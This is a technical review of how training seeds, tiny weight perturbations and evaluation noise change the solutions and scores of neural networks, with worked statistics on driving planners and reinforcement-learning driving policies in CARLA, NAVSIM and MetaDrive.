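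$$B(\theta,\theta')=\max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\Bigl[L\bigl(\alpha\theta+(1-\alpha)\theta'\bigr)-\alpha L(\theta)-(1-\alpha)L(\theta')\Bigr]$$

If the networks at the ends of a line have losses of 0.1 and 0.2 and the network halfway between them has a loss of 1.0, the excess loss halfway is 1.0 − 0.15 = 0.85. Kwok and colleagues evaluated 11 evenly spaced points on each line.

A high barrier can appear between two networks that drive identically. Let $x_1$ be high when the car is close to the left lane marking and $x_2$ when it is close to the right one, and let positive commands steer right. The network

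$$\hat s=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$$

steers away from whichever marking is near. Its hidden units have outgoing weights of 1 and −1. A second network with the two units in the opposite order gives the same commands. Halfway between them, both hidden units have incoming weights (0.5, 0.5) and an outgoing weight of (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so the network never steers at all. The loss is high there only because the average mixes units that do different jobs. After swapping the units back, the two lists of weights coincide and the barrier is zero.

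Researchers therefore align the hidden units before they interpret a barrier. There are too many orderings to try, so Kwok and colleagues used an algorithm that looks for the ordering with the smallest distance between the weights. The algorithm may miss an ordering with a lower barrier, so the barrier measured after alignment is an upper limit on the lowest barrier any ordering would give.

### How sensitivity falls during training

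At the start of training, a perturbation of 0.01% reliably produced a large barrier. Kwok and colleagues then applied changes of that size to fewer and fewer weights, down to about one in a million. This still produced a barrier, although the change was well below the noise from GPU rounding.

Sensitivity fell quickly during training. The same perturbations produced much smaller barriers when Kwok and colleagues applied them about 125 steps (0.5%) into training. Halfway through training, only a perturbation of about 10% of the initial weights' size produced a barrier. Direction made little difference to whether a perturbation at the start of training produced a barrier, but it mattered for later perturbations.

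Aligning the units didn't lower the barriers. Kwok and colleagues take this as evidence that the copies had learned different functions, although they can't rule out that a better alignment would succeed. Their other measurements support this interpretation. Larger and earlier perturbations led to less similar signals in the last layers. When they averaged the outputs of the two networks, the average was more accurate where the signals differed more, except in vision transformers, a newer kind of image network. Averaging wouldn't improve accuracy if both networks computed the same function. All the ResNet-20 networks had test accuracies between 88% and 90%, so a developer looking only at accuracy would hardly have noticed that they had diverged.

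Raising the learning rate more gradually at the start of training reduced the sensitivity, and so did using a wider network with 8 layers instead of 20. Kwok and colleagues speculate that the wider network behaves more like the infinitely wide one in the theory. Even with both changes, a perturbation at the start still produced barriers. The paper's main text and appendix contradict each other on whether larger batches and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, increase or reduce the sensitivity.

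Kwok and colleagues also perturbed networks that had already learned another task. One was a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, and then retrained on CIFAR-10. When the earlier training was long enough, the barriers were 0.00 for perturbations up to 1%. The weights of the two copies still ended about 40 units apart, so the copies had moved apart within one valley. This distance was nearly the same for perturbations of 0.001% and 0.1%. The pattern was less regular with language models, where the BERT model with the most earlier training showed the largest barriers on two of five tasks.

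### Why small differences grow or shrink

A loss with one weight shows how a small difference can decide the outcome. Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025), in *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, use

$$V(w)=\tfrac14w^4-\tfrac12w^2$$

which has valleys at −1 and 1 and a ridge between them at 0. With a small learning rate, training from 0.01 ends at 1 and training from −0.01 ends at −1. Training from 0.9 also ends at 1, so starting values of 0.01 and 0.9 give the same solution even though they are much further apart.

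Each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance between two nearby runs by about $|1-\eta c|$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $c$ is the curvature of the loss at that point. On the ridge $c=-1$, so the factor is $1+\eta$ and the runs separate. At the bottom of either valley $c=2$, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the factor is 0.8 and the runs approach each other. If the learning rate is above 1, the steps are too long for this curvature, so the factor exceeds 1 and the runs separate even at the bottom of the valley.

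For a network with many weights, researchers describe this growth with a Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$, where the distance between two nearby runs grows roughly as $d(t)=d(0)\,e^{\lambda t}$. A positive exponent is the usual sign of chaos. Jiménez-González and colleagues estimated the exponent for a network with one hidden layer of 64 units that classifies handwritten digits. They used 50 sets of initial values and made slightly different copies of each set by changing each weight by at most $10^{-8}$. Every step used all 60,000 training images, so there was no shuffling.

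At a learning rate of 10, the average exponent was about 0.68 per step, so the distance almost doubled with each step. In the case Jiménez-González and colleagues show in detail, the exponential growth lasted about 30 steps, which at that rate would multiply the distance by about 700 million. There was no such growth at small learning rates, and training became chaotic between 1 and 10. Training reached 90% accuracy fastest at about 7.5, where nearly all initial values led to chaotic separation. A developer who tunes the learning rate for speed might therefore choose one at which the initial values matter most, though the researchers leave open whether the result carries over to training with small random batches.

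A follow-up paper, *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa, 2026), used the same network of about 50,000 weights and reduced each training run to one number per step. These numbers were enough to recover the Lyapunov exponent and the time after which two runs stop separating. The method makes chaos easier to measure, but the paper adds no evidence from larger networks.

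Kwok and colleagues saw no exponential growth in either the weight distance or the barrier for ResNet-20. They trained with small batches and a changing learning rate, so the two results don't contradict each other. Still, a Lyapunov exponent from a small network is a poor predictor of how fast large networks diverge.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, also found that networks are most sensitive to perturbations early in training. They applied a perturbation of size $10^{-7}$ to ResNet-20 and to VGG-16, a 16-layer image network, both trained on CIFAR-10. Perturbing the network before a turning point led to barriers and to networks that classified many test images differently, while perturbing it later had far less effect. (They calculate the barrier by subtracting the unweighted average of the two end losses, which makes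 almost no difference when those losses are similar.) The turning point came at about step 2,500 for VGG-16 and between steps 100 and 500 for ResNet-20, which roughly agrees with the rapid fall that Kwok and colleagues measured.

Zhou and colleagues also tracked the kernel from the wide-network formula. It changed a lot during the early phase, then kept changing, but only within a narrow range of directions. The formula assumes the kernel is fixed from the first step, so it fails worst in the early phase, when small differences determine which solution training reaches.

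### Do these results reach driving networks?

None of these experiments trained a network to drive, although older driving networks were small enough to test this way. NVIDIA's 2016 steering network had about 250,000 weights, more than the digit classifier but fewer than the ResNet-20 that Kwok and colleagues used. Kwok and colleagues also tested vision transformers with up to 632 million weights and a language model with about a billion, but only by retraining networks that had already learned something else. Earlier and larger perturbations led to larger barriers in those tests too.

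Every network that Kwok and colleagues trained from random values was sensitive at the start of training, so a driving network trained that way probably is too. The partly pretrained driving network of Codevilla and colleagues lies somewhere between a network trained from random values and a fully pretrained one. Loss barriers and disagreements on photographs don't show how much the driving would differ. Two networks in separate valleys of the loss might brake within a few centimetres of each other, or one might fail to detect a pedestrian.

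### What fixing the seed achieves

The initial values only partly determine which solution training reaches. During the first few hundred steps, a single different batch or a rounding error can have the same effect as a different starting point. To repeat a training run, a developer therefore has to fix the data order and the GPU arithmetic as well as the initial weights.

In reinforcement learning, the simulator also belongs on that list. *GzDRL* (Haridevan, Kang and Shan, 2026) describes a system for training drones in Gazebo, a widely used robotics simulator. Developers often connect the learning program to Gazebo through messages that arrive after varying delays, so the same action can take effect at a different moment each time. GzDRL runs both programs in one process and advances the simulator only after applying the network's action. Over 100 repeats of the same task, the drone's path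 was effectively identical with GzDRL, whereas the paths diverged in the usual set-up.

Haridevan and colleagues then trained a network to make a drone hover, five times with the same seed and five times with different seeds. Each run lasted 500,000 simulated steps on the same hardware. They compared the saved networks by their hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from all of a network's weights, and two networks' hashes almost certainly differ if any weight does.

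| Five training runs each | Final reward, mean ± standard deviation | Saved networks with identical hashes |
|---|---|---|
| Same seed | 18.43 ± 0.00 | 100% |
| Different seeds | 18.08 ± 1.27 | 0% |

The zero in the same-seed row means that Haridevan and colleagues got the same network all five times. Its reward of 18.43 is well within the spread of the other runs, and a different seed could as easily have given 17 or 19. An important limit for driving is that the guarantee covers only positions, speeds and similar values that the network receives directly from the simulator, not rendered camera images.

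Repeating a training run exactly helps developers find faults and prove which data and code produced a network. It is less useful for comparing two versions of the training data. If a developer adds a few recorded scenes and trains again with the same seed, the batches change from the first steps. Evidence from Kwok and colleagues suggests that this is more than enough to make training reach a different solution, so the two networks may drive differently for reasons unrelated to the new scenes.

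## How differently does a policy drive when only the training seed changes?

A policy is the rule a trained network uses to turn its observations into driving commands. To measure how much the policy depends on the seed, researchers train the same network on the same recordings several times with different seeds and let each version drive. Codevilla and colleagues did this with twelve training runs in 2019 and reported large differences, especially in dense traffic. One recent planner completed almost the same share of its test routes with each of three seeds, but it had already learned to drive before those training runs began. The widest spread comes from reinforcement learning, where one of ten policies trained with different seeds exceeded a high safety-cost limit in 14% of its test drives and another did so in 60%.

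### Twelve training runs

Codevilla and colleagues recorded more than 400 hours of simulated driving in one CARLA town with 2.9 km of road. They kept 100 hours after filtering and used 10 hours for most experiments. The expert program drove at 35 km/h on straight roads and about 15 km/h in turns. It braked for pedestrians and for cars ahead, and never changed lanes or overtook. All the recordings show this single style of driving, so a network that drives in a clearly different style did not copy that style from a second expert.

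The CILRS network processes the camera image with a 34-layer residual network. It also takes the car's speed as input, and another output estimates that speed from the image alone.

The test, called NoCrash, has three tasks: driving in an empty town, in regular traffic and in dense traffic. Each task has 25 routes, which the network drives in several kinds of weather, in the training town and in a second town. An episode succeeds if the car reaches its destination in time. Any collision above a fixed strength ends the episode as a failure, but running a red light does not. In the empty training town, a CILRS network succeeded in 97% of its episodes although it drove through 47% of the red lights.

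To describe the effect of chance, Codevilla and colleagues split the variance of a policy's score into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_D\left[\mathrm{Var}_I(\pi\mid D)\right]+\mathrm{Var}_D\left(\mathbb{E}_I[\pi\mid D]\right)$$

Here $D$ is the training dataset and $I$ is the random initialisation. The first part is the variance between runs on the same dataset, averaged over datasets. The second is the variance between the datasets' average results. Suppose two runs on one dataset succeed in 40% and 60% of episodes, and two runs on another succeed in 60% and 80%. Within each dataset the variance is 100 squared percentage points. The two averages, 50% and 70%, also have a variance of 100, so the total is 200.

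If the dataset stays the same, only the variation caused by the seed remains. Codevilla and colleagues estimated this variation by training the same model twelve times with different seeds. They did this once with random initial values throughout and once with image-processing layers already trained to classify ImageNet photographs.

| Task | Reported variance, random initial values | Reported variance, ImageNet pretraining |
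|---|---|---|
| Empty town | 23% | 4% |
| Regular traffic | 26% | 12% |
| Dense traffic | 42% | 38% |

Pretraining reduced the spread a lot in the empty town and very little in dense traffic. Codevilla and colleagues take the remaining spread as a sign that the order of the training samples matters too. That is plausible, since a single different batch early in training can change the solution an image classifier reaches. But the experiment doesn't isolate the order, because the layers after the image-processing part still started from random values and simulator runs were not exactly repeatable. A cleaner test would fix all the initial values and change only the order.

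### What the percentages can mean

The paper labels these figures as variances, calculated from the formula above, but also concludes that the success rate "can change by up to 42%". A variance is an average squared deviation, which is different from a change in the success rate and would be measured in squared percentage points. The appendix contains more results but does not explain which statistic the table holds.

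The 42% figure cannot be the variance of a success rate expressed as a fraction between 0 and 1, because that variance can't exceed about 0.27 over twelve runs. It could in principle be a standard deviation of 42 percentage points, but only if almost every network succeeded either nearly always or nearly never. In dense traffic, the main CILRS network succeeded in 42% of episodes under training conditions and 24% in the new town and weather.

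Two readings remain:

- The figures are variances in squared percentage points. The standard deviation in dense traffic is then $\sqrt{42}\approx6.5$ points, or 6.2 with pretraining.
- The figures are ranges. The best of the twelve networks then succeeded in dense traffic 42 points more often than the worst.

The table's label and the formula support the first reading, while the percent signs and the sentence in the text support the second. The first reading is literal and more cautious, because it doesn't imply a larger effect than the paper documents. The effect of pretraining looks similar either way. In the empty town, the standard deviation falls from 4.8 to 2 points on the first reading, and the range falls from 23 to 4 points on the second.

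On the first reading, much of the spread could come from the test itself. Suppose a network has a 42% chance of success in each episode and drives 100 episodes, which is what 25 routes in the four training weathers would give. Chance alone can then produce a variance of up to 42 × 58 / 100 ≈ 24 squared points, more than half of the reported 38 or 42, even if the networks do not differ. The paper does not specify whether each of the twelve networks was tested more than once.

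### Two seeds with different faults

The clearest evidence that the networks themselves differed comes from Codevilla and colleagues' comparison of two of them, S1 and S2. Both started with ImageNet weights and trained on the same 10 hours of data, with the same settings except for the seed. Both then drove in dense traffic in the new town and weather.

S1 collided with other vehicles much more often than S2. It seemed to have learned a less general way of braking and tended to run into the cars ahead. S2 completed more episodes and crashed less, but it ran out of time more often because it kept stopping, even when there was no hazard. In the throttle records, S1 was also much more likely to apply a high throttle.

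A success rate would hide part of this difference, because NoCrash counts crashes and timeouts equally as failures. A passenger driven by S1 risks an accident, while one driven by S2 risks arriving late or being hit from behind after a needless stop. Codevilla and colleagues chose these two networks as an illustration, so the comparison does not show how typical this contrast is among the twelve.

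More recent scores have a similar weakness. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) compares several driving systems in CARLA, partly on gaps too narrow to pass. The planner TF++ stopped at every blocked gap but had the lowest driving score, 59.5. Another planner, BridgeDrive, scored 71.8 although it made the right decision less often than any other system tested. These are different planners rather than different seeds, but the same scores would hide a difference like the one between S1 and S2.

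### The inertia problem

S2's needless stops resemble a fault that Codevilla and colleagues found in many of their networks and named the inertia problem. Suppose a car waits at a red light for 30 seconds, recorded at ten frames per second. The expert presses the throttle in only the last one or two of these 300 frames at zero speed. A network that never presses the throttle at zero speed matches the expert in more than 99% of them, but when it drives, it stops at the first red light and stays there.

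Codevilla and colleagues counted a failure as inertia if the car had stood still without throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out. Such failures became more common as they added training data. In the empty second town with new weather, a network trained on 10 hours succeeded in 91% of episodes and timed out in 4%, while one trained on 100 hours succeeded in 55% and timed out in 42%. The seed could explain part of the difference between these two networks, but inertia failures also rose with more data when averaged over four training runs for each amount. They argue that this happens because the extra hours add repeats of common situations, such as waiting, faster than new ones.

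The speed-estimating output of CILRS is a partial remedy, as some cars still failed to set off. To estimate the speed from a picture, the image-processing layers have to detect visual signs of how fast the car should be moving, such as a clear road ahead or the state of a traffic light. The network's acceleration output then depends less on the speed reading. In the empty second town with new weather, the success rate was 90% with the speed-estimating output and 66% without it.

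The inertia problem is mostly structural in D'Amour and colleagues' sense, so retraining with a new seed is unlikely to remove it. The seed may still affect how strongly a network relies on the misleading cue. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) reports something similar for a robot arm that learned from human demonstrations. With SmolVLA, one of the four control networks tested, the main difference between seeds was whether the arm started moving at all. The recordings began with an idle period, and chance in training appeared to determine how strongly each network learned to stay idle. No seed was reliably better across different amounts of data, so a developer could not find a good seed once and keep using it.

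### Do correlated samples increase the sensitivity?

Codevilla and colleagues suspected that training for driving is especially sensitive to chance because neighbouring frames are so alike that each adds little information to the one before. They recorded ten frames per second on drives of one to five minutes, so 10 hours of data contain 360,000 frames but only about 240 drives.

However, their training program drew each batch at random from the whole dataset, so most frames in a batch came from different drives, and training did not follow the order of events within a drive. But because the frames are similar, the dataset contains far fewer distinct situations than the frame count suggests. This leaves more cues that always occur together, like the closing gap and the brake lights in the two-weight braking network.

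The paper does not test correlated samples against independent ones, so the size of this effect is unknown. Kwok and colleagues found strong sensitivity in classifiers trained on separate photographs, so training can depend on chance even without correlated samples, though correlation may make the dependence worse.

### How much of the spread comes from the test?

A developer who trains several networks and tests each one once sees seed variance and evaluation variance mixed together. If the two are independent and each network takes the test $m$ times, the variance of the networks' average scores is

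$$\sigma^2_{\text{observed}}=\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{test}}}{m}$$

Suppose the scores of several networks have a standard deviation of 6 points after one test each, while repeated tests of a single network have a standard deviation of 4.8. The seed variance is then 36 − 23 = 13, or a standard deviation of 3.6 points. The developer has to repeat both the training and the test to calculate this.

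*On the Choice of Data for Efficient Training and Validation* (Klingner, Müller and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect of repeating the test. The tested network, TransFuser, combines a camera image with distance measurements from a laser scanner and outputs a short path for a conventional controller to follow. The test consisted of ten long routes in a CARLA town not included in the training data. Its driving score runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of the route completed with deductions for collisions, running red lights and other infractions.

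| Driver | Driving score over three tests, mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|
| TransFuser, about 100,000 training images | 16.8 ± 4.6 |
| TransFuser, about 160,000 training images | 28.8 ± 2.6 |
| TransFuser, about 220,000 training images | 32.2 ± 4.8 |
| The expert program that produced the training data | 46.8 ± 7.2 |

The expert in the last row follows hand-written rules and has no training seed, so its spread of 7.2 points is entirely evaluation variance. With only ten routes, a single blocked car can change the total considerably.

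Klingner and colleagues also trained the network twice on the same 160,000 images with different seeds. At the end of training, the two networks scored 26.3 and 17.5. This 8.8-point gap is weak evidence of a seed effect. If a single test has a standard deviation of 4.8 points, the difference between two tests of the same network has a standard deviation of about 6.8 points, so a gap this large is not unusual.

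The comparison also depended on which saved version of each network they tested. They trained for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, and tested a saved version every five epochs. Within one training run, the test score moved between about 5 and 35 and had not settled by the end. Choosing the version that did best on 22 short validation routes gave scores of 26.3 and 26.5 for the two seeds, while choosing it with 160 very short routes gave 32.7 and 13.7.

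Evaluation variance can affect which network a developer keeps. Klingner and colleagues repeated the validation drives on the same 22 routes with a different simulator seed. For the network with the most training data, they then selected a different saved version from the same training run. It scored 20.5 in the final test, compared with 26.7 for the version selected first.

*Beyond Infraction Scores* reports that results in newer versions of CARLA are still not repeatable, even when the tester fixes the seed for the surrounding traffic, so one test drive is only one sample of the possible outcomes. *CLOVER* (2026) notes that NAVSIM, by contrast, gives a trained network the same score every time, so any spread in scores between training seeds comes from training.

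The robot-arm experiments in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* show why the distinction matters. When a control network called ACT was trained with four different seeds on the same amount of data, the results differed no more than repeated tests would explain. Diffusion Policy, another control network, varied both between seeds and between repeated tests of one trained network. Its success dipped at 100 demonstrations, but two seeds for each amount of data are too few to tell whether the dip was real.

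### Three seeds of a recent planner

Current planners complete far more routes than CILRS did, and their results vary less between training runs. In *MOVER*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) added a module to an existing planner, BridgeDrive-LEAD. The module learns which parts of a scene to give extra weight, and is meant to use evidence that changes little over time, such as a pedestrian waiting at the kerb. They trained it with three seeds and tested each version on the 220 Bench2Drive routes.

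They also trained two controls with the same three seeds. One, called uniform routing, had the module but gave every part of the scene equal weight. For the other, they continued training the original planner without the module. They used ResWorld, a separate planner they had adapted to CARLA, as a further reference.

| Success rate on 220 routes | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Best minus worst, in routes |
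|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOVER | 90.00% | 88.64% | 90.91% | 5 |
| Uniform routing | 89.09% | 88.18% | 88.64% | 2 |
| Further training only | 88.64% | 87.27% | 88.64% | 3 |
| ResWorld, adapted to CARLA | 78.18% | 75.91% | 77.73% | 5 |

The seed changed the result by at most five routes out of 220. Even this small spread may not come from the networks. All four planners did worst with seed 1, although no seed should be bad for every design. Li and colleagues matched the simulator conditions across the planners, so slightly harder conditions in the seed 1 runs could have lowered all four scores. With only three seeds, the shared worst seed could also be a coincidence.

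MOVER beat uniform routing with every seed, by 0.91, 0.46 and 2.27 percentage points. The average gain is 1.21 points, or fewer than three routes. The differences have a standard deviation of 0.94, and for three pairs the 95% interval uses a multiplier of 4.30:

$$1.21\pm4.30\times\frac{0.94}{\sqrt3}\approx1.21\pm2.34$$

The interval runs from −1.13 to 3.55 points, so the data are compatible with a small loss as well as a gain. The same version won all three pairs, but this is weak evidence, because one version would win all three a quarter of the time even if neither were better. Li and colleagues describe the gain as consistent in direction but not statistically resolved.

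MOVER averaged 89.85%, which was 1.67 points higher than the control that received further training (interval 0.37 to 2.97). But the control averaged only 88.18%, while the published results for BridgeDrive-LEAD average 89.25% over three seeds, so part of MOVER's gain may reflect a weak control.

The three networks may have driven differently despite their similar success rates. Li and colleagues counted infractions only for the MOVER network with seed 0. It failed on 22 routes. Its infractions included collisions with vehicles on nine routes and failures to yield to an emergency vehicle on five. Without the same counts for the other two networks, nobody can tell whether one was more aggressive and another more hesitant, as S1 and S2 were.

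### Why the 2019 and 2026 results are not comparable

For the four planners, the standard deviation of the success rate between seeds is about 0.5 to 1.2 points. This is much smaller than the 2019 result for dense traffic, on any plausible reading of that result, but it doesn't show that training has become less dependent on its initial values.

The biggest difference is where training started. The 2019 networks started from random weights or from weights pretrained to classify photographs, whereas MOVER and its two controls started from a planner that already completed 87.73% of the routes. Because all three runs started from the same trained planner, they had less opportunity to diverge. To measure the full effect of the initial values, Li and colleagues would have had to train the base planner from scratch with each seed.

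The experts differ too. The 2019 expert followed simple rules in one town, whereas BridgeDrive-LEAD learned from a newer expert called LEAD. The choice of expert alone can have a large effect. In the published results that Li and colleagues compile, BridgeDrive completes 74.99% of the routes when it learns from an older expert and 89.25% when it learns from LEAD.

The tests also differ. In NoCrash, the car drives to a destination through traffic, and the episode ends at the first serious collision. Its hardest version uses a town and weather absent from the training data. Bench2Drive uses short routes built around particular traffic situations. A planner that completes 90% of them can improve by at most 22 routes, and scores tend to bunch together near the top of the scale.

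The number of runs also matters if the 2019 figures are ranges. If results follow a bell curve, the gap between the highest and lowest averages about 1.7 standard deviations for three runs and 3.3 for twelve. Twelve runs of MOVER would therefore probably show a range of more than five routes.

*Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) addresses the 2019 question more directly by testing five independently trained networks in two CARLA towns that were excluded from training. It reports closed-loop results averaged over the five networks and lists the training seeds separately from the evaluation seeds, so other researchers can repeat either part.

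### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, each run also produces its own training data. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) reports results for individual seeds in MetaDrive, a simulator that assembles road maps from blocks. The paper's Easy, Medium and Hard settings have progressively denser traffic and larger maps.

The baseline method, PPO-Lagrangian, gives the network a reward for its driving task and a separate cost for unsafe events such as collisions. In simplified form, training maximises

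$$\text{reward}-\lambda\times\text{cost}$$

The method raises $\lambda$ when the average cost per episode exceeds a budget of 25 and lowers it when the cost is below. Tetteh and Fleming call an episode a catastrophe if its cost exceeds 100, four times the budget. They tested each trained policy in 50 episodes with fixed traffic and no randomness in its actions, which removes most of the evaluation variance.

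| MetaDrive setting | Training seeds | Catastrophe rate, average | Lowest to highest seed | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 | 14.0% | 10% to 20% | 4.3 points |
| Medium | 5 | 26.0% | 6% to 36% | 10.5 points |
| Hard | 10 | 31.6% | 14% to 60% | 12.2 points |

On Hard, the best policy had 7 catastrophes in 50 episodes and the worst had 30. Their average costs per episode were 57 and 357. The small number of test episodes cannot easily explain this spread. If all ten policies had the same 31.6% risk of catastrophe per episode and each drove 50 independent episodes, their catastrophe rates would have a standard deviation of about 6.6 points, roughly half the standard deviation Tetteh and Fleming observed.

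A good seed for one training set-up can be a bad one for another. Seed 789 produced the safest baseline policy on both Medium and Hard. Tetteh and Fleming then added a reward bonus based on CLIP, a network that rates how well a picture matches a written description. On Medium, the policy with this bonus and seed 789 had a catastrophe rate of 40%, the worst of the five, compared with 6% for the baseline with the same seed.

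Averaged over ten seeds on Hard, the bonus reduced the catastrophe rate from 31.6% to 19.4%. The 95% interval for the change is −21.8 to −3.2 points. On Easy, the rate rose from 14.0% to 32.7%. The reduction on Hard may come partly from policies that drove less. The car incurred no cost but earned very little reward in 28.6% of the episodes with the bonus, compared with 5.2% for the baseline, and a policy can avoid collisions by hardly moving, as S2 did in 2019.

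Tetteh and Fleming trained the version with the bonus a second time, with the same effective configuration and five seeds per setting. The average catastrophe rates of the two sets differed by 7.5 points on Easy, 6.8 on Medium and 8.2 on Hard. Four of the Hard seeds appeared in both sets, and for those the difference was 11.5 points, so reusing the seed numbers did not reproduce the policies. Because that difference is almost as large as the 12.2-point improvement on Hard, they treat the direction of the improvement as detectable but its size as imprecise.

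## How far do planning scores vary between training runs, and how many runs does it take to tell?

The few researchers who have trained a recent planner several times and published every score report very different amounts of variation. Three training runs of one planner on nuScenes gave collision rates with a standard deviation of about a quarter of their average. Three runs of another planner on NAVSIM scored within 0.02 points of each other on a scale of 100. Both tests use fixed recordings, so randomness in the evaluation does not explain the difference. *SUV* (2026) checked this for NAVSIM by scoring one trained network six times with the same inference seed, and the score was 90.84 every time. Three runs give only a rough idea of the spread, and a small lead of one planner over another can easily come from their seeds.

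### Repeated training on nuScenes and NAVSIM

In *PRISM*, Havrylov, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) retrained a small version of VAD, a planner that converts camera images into a compact description of lanes and road users and then plans a path. Over three runs, the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path was 0.44 ± 0.03 m one second ahead and 1.17 ± 0.10 m three seconds ahead, where ± gives the standard deviation between runs. The rate at which the plan collided with something in the recording was 0.74 ± 0.13% at one second and 1.10 ± 0.29% at three.

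NAVSIM uses a different kind of score. As *S2Planner* (2026) explains, each proposed path covers the next four seconds, and its score is

$$\text{PDMS}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

NC measures whether the car avoids at-fault collisions, DAC whether it stays on the drivable area, EP its progress, TTC the time margin before a possible collision, and C comfort. Each term runs from 0 to 1, and papers usually multiply the combined score by 100. A plan with 0.8 for EP and 1 for every other term scores 91.7. A plan with 0 for NC scores 0 regardless of the other terms.

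The planner in *CLOVER* proposes 64 paths for each case, and a scorer, trained to predict the terms of this formula, picks one. Training it with three seeds gave 94.488, 94.502 and 94.492, a standard deviation of 0.007. The runs were almost as close on the extended score of NAVSIM's second version, where they differed by 0.014 points. (The table there lists the difference as below 0.01, but its own three scores contradict this.)

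In *NativeDrive*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found more variation on the same NAVSIM test. They adapted a large model, pretrained to understand and generate text and images, to predict driving paths. They also tried adding a second training task, in which the model produced one of three images: a colour-coded map of the road and traffic in the current camera image, the same kind of map one second ahead, or the camera image one second ahead.

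| Training tasks | Seed 41 | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving path only | 88.21 | 88.11 | 88.37 | 88.23 ± 0.13 |
| Path and current map | 88.44 | 88.82 | 88.65 | 88.64 ± 0.19 |
| Path and future map | 88.39 | 88.67 | 88.45 | 88.50 ± 0.15 |
| Path and future image | 88.47 | 88.40 | 88.62 | 88.50 ± 0.11 |

The path-only version varied about 18 times as much as CLOVER, so the NAVSIM test does not by itself make training runs agree.

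### How uncertain is a spread measured from three runs?

Suppose the results of many training runs would follow a bell curve with a true standard deviation $\sigma$, and a researcher estimates it as $s$ from $n$ runs. The quantity $(n-1)s^2/\sigma^2$ then follows a known distribution, the chi-square distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. Rearranging it gives a 95% interval for the true value:

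$$s\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{0.975}}}\;\le\;\sigma\;\le\;s\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{0.025}}}$$

For three runs, the two chi-square values are 7.38 and 0.0506, so the interval extends from 0.52 to 6.3 times the estimate. It extends much further above the estimate than below it because three results often fall close together by chance, even when the true spread is large.

| Training runs | 95% interval, as a multiple of the estimate | Interval for an estimate of 0.29 |
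|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 0.15 to 1.8 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 0.17 to 0.83 |
| 12 | 0.71 to 1.7 | 0.21 to 0.49 |
| 30 | 0.80 to 1.3 | 0.23 to 0.39 |

Going from three runs to five removes most of the uncertainty at the upper end of the interval. After that, the interval narrows slowly, and even with 30 runs an uncertainty of 20% to 30% remains.

The estimate of 0.29 is for VAD's collision rate. Its upper limit of 1.8 percentage points is not realistic, because a collision rate can't be negative and a bell curve that wide around an average of 1.10% would extend far below zero. The calculation shows how little three runs rule out, but it doesn't imply that some run of VAD will have a collision rate of 4%.

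The next table applies the same calculation to the other planners. A standard deviation in metres can't be compared directly with one in points, so the last column divides each by the average error. For NAVSIM, the error is how far the score falls below the maximum of 100.

| Planner and measure | Measured by | Runs | Mean ± standard deviation | 95% interval for the standard deviation | Share of the error |
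|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD, collision rate at 3 s | Havrylov and colleagues | 3 | 1.10 ± 0.29% | 0.15 to 1.8 | 26% |
| VAD, path error at 3 s | Havrylov and colleagues | 3 | 1.17 ± 0.10 m | 0.05 to 0.63 | 9% |
| NativeDrive, path only, NAVSIM score | Fan and colleagues | 3 | 88.23 ± 0.13 | 0.07 to 0.82 | 1% |
| CLOVER, NAVSIM score | *CLOVER* | 3 | 94.494 ± 0.007 | 0.004 to 0.045 | 0.1% |

CLOVER's interval ends below the point where NativeDrive's begins, so luck is an unlikely explanation for the difference between these two.

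A researcher who has tested several versions of a planner can combine their spreads to get a better estimate without extra training. If all four versions of NativeDrive vary equally between runs, their twelve runs together give a standard deviation of 0.15, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.28.

Showing that one method trains more consistently than another takes far more runs. With three runs each, one standard deviation has to be more than six times the other before the difference is statistically significant. Havrylov and colleagues compared two versions of VAD whose path errors at three seconds were 0.87 ± 0.02 m and 0.87 ± 0.06 m. They preferred the first partly because of its lower variance, but chance could easily produce a threefold difference in standard deviation.

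### Why might some planners vary so much less?

**Rare events** are the explanation with the most direct support. Across the same three VAD networks, tested on the same recordings, the standard deviation was 9% of the average for path error and 26% for collision rate. Collisions are rare, so a few more or fewer can change the rate a lot. Li and colleagues scored MOVER on 5,119 nuScenes frames at three time horizons, or 15,357 combinations. If VAD's collision rate covers the same frames, its average of 1.10% is about 56 frames, with a standard deviation of about 15.

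Even if collisions were independent, a count of 56 would vary by about 7. The variation beyond that may come from clusters of collisions. According to *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), the 6,019 frames in the nuScenes validation set come from only 150 scenes, and frames from the same scene are strongly correlated. A network that misjudges one parked van may therefore collide with it in several successive frames. The rarity of collisions can't be the whole explanation, though, because VAD's path error also varied much more than CLOVER's score.

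Averaging over many cases makes a total score more stable when the differences between two networks go in both directions and partly cancel. NAVSIM averages 12,146 cases. If two networks differed by about 18 points in a typical case, at random and independently, their averages would differ by about 0.16 points.

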